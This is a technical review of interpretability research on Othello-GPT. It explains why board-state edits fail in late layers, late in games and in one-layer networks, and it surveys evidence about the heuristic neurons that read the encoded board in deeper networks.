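The Harvard group's edits had little effect in the last two layers of a network, late in the game, and in networks with only one layer. The group's explanation for late layers has held up well. Later evidence contradicts the published explanation for late games, and the conclusion about one-layer networks doesn't follow from the experiment.

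### Late layers

In the four-layer and eight-layer networks, Chiu and colleagues found that edits in the last two layers barely changed the logits. This surprised them because probes on those layers of 8L8H classified 99.5% of squares correctly. They proposed that the network finishes computing the board state in its middle layers and uses it there to choose moves.

A toy network with two numbers shows how a board can stay readable after it stops affecting the output. The first number, b, stores the state of one disc, +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". The second, s, starts at 0 and is the score of a move that is legal only if the disc is "yours". One layer sets s to −b and leaves b unchanged, and the output depends only on s.

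If the disc is "yours", the vector (b, s) is (−1, 0) before the layer and (−1, 1) after it. Changing b to +1 before the layer gives (1, −1) after it, so the move's score falls from 1 to −1. Making the same change after the layer gives (1, 1), so the score stays at 1. A probe can read b perfectly both before and after the layer.

Othello-GPT can behave like this because each layer adds to the residual stream, and information stays there until a later layer cancels it. Training doesn't push the network to cancel the board information as long as it doesn't interfere with the move scores.

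Nanda and colleagues found that the move scores are largely in place before the last layers. After every layer, they applied the map that normally turns the final activations into logits. The top-ranked move was illegal 21.5% of the time after layer 1, 7.9% after layer 4, 1.5% after layer 6 and 0.4% after layer 7. This test is lenient because it only checks the top-ranked move, so the last layers may still need to correct the scores of the others.

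Edits fail in deep layers because later layers mostly don't use the board. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the edits fail because the board is already final there, but a finished board would be a good target for edits if later layers still used it. In the four-layer network, edits already fail at layer 3, where the board is about as readable as at layer 3 of 8L8H. The distance from the output seems to matter more than how complete the board is.

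Baldwin ran a much larger test on an eight-layer network he had trained himself. He paired partial move sequences from different games and replaced the activation vector of one with a vector built from the other's board. To build it, he chose a score for every possible state of every square and multiplied these scores by the probe's pseudo-inverse. He then measured how much probability the network gave to illegal moves.

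Across about 28,000 replacements, those at layers 4 and 5 worked best, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6. After replacements at earlier layers, the encoded board mostly reverted to the real one. Replacements at later layers left out information the network needed to predict legal moves.

Baldwin's method overwrites the whole vector, so his late replacements fail differently from the Harvard edits. In the toy network, a late replacement would turn (−1, 1) into (1, 0) and erase the move's score, whereas a late Harvard edit leaves the old score in place. His result supports the idea that late layers hold move information outside the encoded board, but it doesn't show whether they still use the board.

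The comparison also suggests that the Harvard group's search for an edited vector started from the original vector. Starting from zeros or random numbers would have erased the move scores in late layers and changed the logits a lot, but the logits barely changed.

Chess shows a similar pattern. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained an eight-layer network on 16 million human games. He found a piece the network was about to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece at one layer, and checked whether the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece.

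| Layer edited | Success rate (%) | Difference from no edit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0 | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 | +1.5 |

With no edit, 41.0% of moves were legal on the altered board, so editing layer 8 had almost no effect, as expected from the toy network. Editing layer 1 made the result much worse. Karvonen notes that single-layer edits need extra strength, and a strong edit at layer 1 probably damages the computation in later layers.

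Later layers also have more chances to undo an early edit in Othello-GPT, because attention keeps bringing in information from unedited positions. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traces an example at the eighth move, where attention heads combine the board computed at earlier positions with the update from the latest move.

Even in the Harvard board swap, where the earlier positions fit both boards, the edited vector may still encode the move actually played, and later layers could recompute that move's captures.

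No single layer is likely to be ideal for editing, because several layers compute the board state and several use it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) concludes that one layer may be enough to read a world model but not to control it.

### Late games

The edits also became less effective as games went on. In the published paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network might rely only on surface statistics late in the game, because the game tree is shrinking. In the project report, they suspected instead that the similarity measure was responsible.

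The shrinking game tree is a weak argument. Few continuations remain late in a game, but the number of possible histories is enormous, so the network will almost never have seen the same sequence in training. Guessing does get easier, because an empty square is more likely to be a legal move when the board is nearly full.

The similarity measure could produce much of the decline by itself. Suppose ten squares are empty before the last move, and all the squares left afterwards are legal whichever move the player chooses. Each version of the game then has nine legal moves, and the two versions share eight. If legal moves score 1 and all others 0, the similarity before the edit is 8/9, so even a perfect edit can add only 0.11. In the earlier example, where White replies to Black's opening on C5 or E3, a perfect edit could add 0.8.

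However, with three empty squares before the last move, the possible gain rises back to 0.5. On these assumptions, the measure can't explain weak effects at the very end of the game.

Nanda and colleagues studied late games more directly. For each move, they found the earliest layer at which a probe read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest layer at which the final map ranked all the legal moves at the top. From about move 30, the legal moves often reached the top at an earlier layer than the one where the probe read the whole board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. This still happened when they required the probe to read only 90% of the board correctly, or only the squares that make the legal moves playable.

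The network still uses its encoded board at this stage. On 1,000 positions after move 30, editing that board reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112, a 94% reduction, compared with 96% in the study's main test of flipped discs. The edits would not have reduced errors if the network relied only on surface statistics.

Nanda and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may have several ways of finding legal moves, including shortcuts for crowded boards, such as checking whether the player's own discs surround an empty square. Alternatively, early layers may produce a rough prediction that later layers refine using the board.

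Either could make single-layer edits less effective late in the game, because the model would already have computed some of the moves before a middle-layer edit. Nanda and colleagues' success rules out the claim that the board no longer matters, but they edited every layer, so the decline in the Harvard results could still be real.

Surface statistics may still play some part. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found neurons that respond mainly to how many moves have been played, regardless of which ones. These neurons could help the network because corners and edges are rarely legal early on, but Lin and colleagues didn't establish how the network uses them.

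### One-layer networks

Probes could roughly read the board state from the one-layer networks, but editing that representation didn't work. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu conclude that shallow networks encode the board without using it to make predictions.

In the project report, Chiu and colleagues give a simpler explanation: the edits probably failed because a probe on a one-layer network can only be applied after the last layer. They then suggest from the same failure that networks may succeed by memorisation. If their explanation is right, the failure is not evidence of memorisation.

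In a one-layer network, the Harvard edit comes after the only feed-forward part. If that part used information about the discs to find legal moves, it had already done so before the edit. The edit's failure therefore doesn't show that the network doesn't use this information. Edits after layer 8 of 8L8H also have almost no effect, and nobody takes that as evidence that 8L8H doesn't use information about the discs.

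The edit had little chance of working anyway, because only the final linear map comes after it, and a linear map can't determine which moves are legal from the encoded squares. Suppose that C1 and F1 are empty, that A1, B1, D1 and E1 hold discs, and that no other line makes C1 legal.

| A1 | B1 | D1 | E1 | Is C1 legal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mine | yours | mine | yours | Yes, by capturing B1 |
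| yours | mine | yours | mine | Yes, by capturing D1 |
| yours | yours | yours | yours | No |
| mine | mine | mine | mine | No |

Across the two legal boards, every square is "mine" once and "yours" once, and the same is true across the two illegal boards. Any weighted sum of the squares therefore gives both pairs the same total, so it can't score both legal boards above both illegal ones. The network needs a nonlinear step to combine the squares, and in a one-layer network that step has to happen inside the only block. The failed edits suggest at most that the final map doesn't rely on a crude weighted sum of the board.

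*MetaOthello* shows the limits of editing after the last layer. One of its networks learned both ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled move names. The researchers gave it ordinary games and rotated its activations to match the scrambled version. Rotating them after any of layers 1 to 7 produced nearly perfect predictions in the scrambled version. Rotating them after layer 8, the last, worked well for the first prediction but got worse as the game went on. According to the researchers, an edit there can relabel the output but can't redirect computation that has already taken place.

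A better test would edit the vector between the attention and feed-forward parts of the one-layer network. Even that vector might not contain a complete board to edit, because the feed-forward part could work out captures and legal moves at the same time from a record of who played where. A two-layer network, which neither Harvard write-up discusses, would be easier to study because an edit after the first layer leaves a whole block to process it.

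So it remains unknown whether one-layer networks use information about the board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) still repeats the claim that shallow models fail to use the representation causally. If one-layer networks don't use board information, they are unlikely to have memorised whole games instead, since random games quickly diverge and even the smallest network usually predicted a legal move. They more plausibly use approximate rules about which squares players have occupied.

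### What reads the board in deeper networks?

Lin and colleagues looked for neurons that detect legal moves. They counted 1,036 board patterns that make a move legal. Each pattern is a line of opposing discs with an empty square at one end and the player's own disc at the other. They treated every feed-forward neuron as a yes/no detector and compared its activity with these patterns on 60,000 boards.

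They found 610 neurons that detected a group of patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. In the fifth to seventh layers (numbered 4 to 6 in the post), neurons specialising in a single move detected 75.2% of all patterns at that threshold. The share rose to 90.6% when they lowered the threshold to 0.9 and also counted neurons that didn't specialise in a single move.

Switching off such neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5%, while the probability for other squares changed by an average of 0.03%. In the last layer, switching them off raised the move's probability by an average of 15%, so the neurons there normally suppress it. Lin and colleagues think this suppression helps the network spread its probability evenly over the legal moves, as its training on random games requires.

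The positions of these neurons match the editing results well. An edit after layer 4 or 5 comes before most of the neurons that promote legal moves, while an edit after layer 7 comes after all of them and can affect only the suppressing neurons in layer 8.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* uses a more general method. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activity through a short series of yes/no questions about the state of the squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Trees at most four questions deep, fitted on 6,000 games, explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer (layer 5 in the study's numbering).

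When the researchers replaced well-explained neurons with the trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons or fixed them at their average activity, especially in the sixth and seventh layers.

They also tested whether neurons matter for the particular patterns they detect. For each square, they chose two patterns that could make it legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column, and switched off the neurons for one of them. When only that pattern made the move legal, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of cases. When only the other pattern made it legal, the same drop occurred in 1.5% of cases. Excluding the 12 squares around the centre, the figures were 7.7% and 0.76%.

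The neurons are therefore fairly specific, but the network usually works without them. Its accuracy on legal moves fell only from almost 100% to 99.4%, and the researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms must be involved.

The model also uses local rules to work out the state of the board. Lin and colleagues describe a neuron in the second layer that responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the encoded states of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule doesn't depend on who owns B4 and C4, so the neuron sometimes fires by mistake, and later layers have to correct the result. The same rule doesn't apply elsewhere on the board.

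From evidence like this, Lin and colleagues conclude that the network probably learned a "bag of heuristics" of many independent local rules, although they can't exclude a single compact algorithm alongside them. These rules are largely compatible with a board representation, since the A4 neuron works by changing the encoded board and the pattern neurons respond to combinations of squares. If the rules computed predictions directly from the list of moves, editing the encoded board would have little effect. Nanda had suggested a similar arrangement in his blog post, with many early circuits computing one world model and many later circuits using it.

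The heuristics are a better argument against the idea that the network applies one general procedure to every square, though this is debatable too. A commenter on the post by Lin and colleagues points out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks, which could look like a mass of unrelated rules if they all ran in parallel. On this view, the network has an algorithm if a short description generates all its rules. The 1,036 legality patterns meet this condition because the rules of Othello generate them. The A4 rule fits less well because it is only approximately correct.

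Another commenter gives a reason to expect approximate rules. A layer can use earlier positions only as they stood after the previous layer. If the network finishes computing the board at layer 5, for example, it can't use the finished boards from earlier moves to compute the current one. It has to work from partly computed boards, and rough rules are one way to do that.

Some of the network's computation doesn't fit local rules. The decision trees in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* don't cover the circuits that carry changes of ownership from one position in the move list to later ones. The paper cites Maar (2025), *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, for these circuits.

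Simple rules may also become harder to find in deeper layers. The UCLA thesis *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* studies a network trained on a 6×6 board, breaking its feed-forward computation into features rather than single neurons. Decision trees described 58.1% of the first layer's features almost perfectly, but only 1.8% of the last layer's. The thesis attributes the gap mainly to the trees lacking suitable descriptions of the board, so the deeper features may follow rules that nobody has thought to test.
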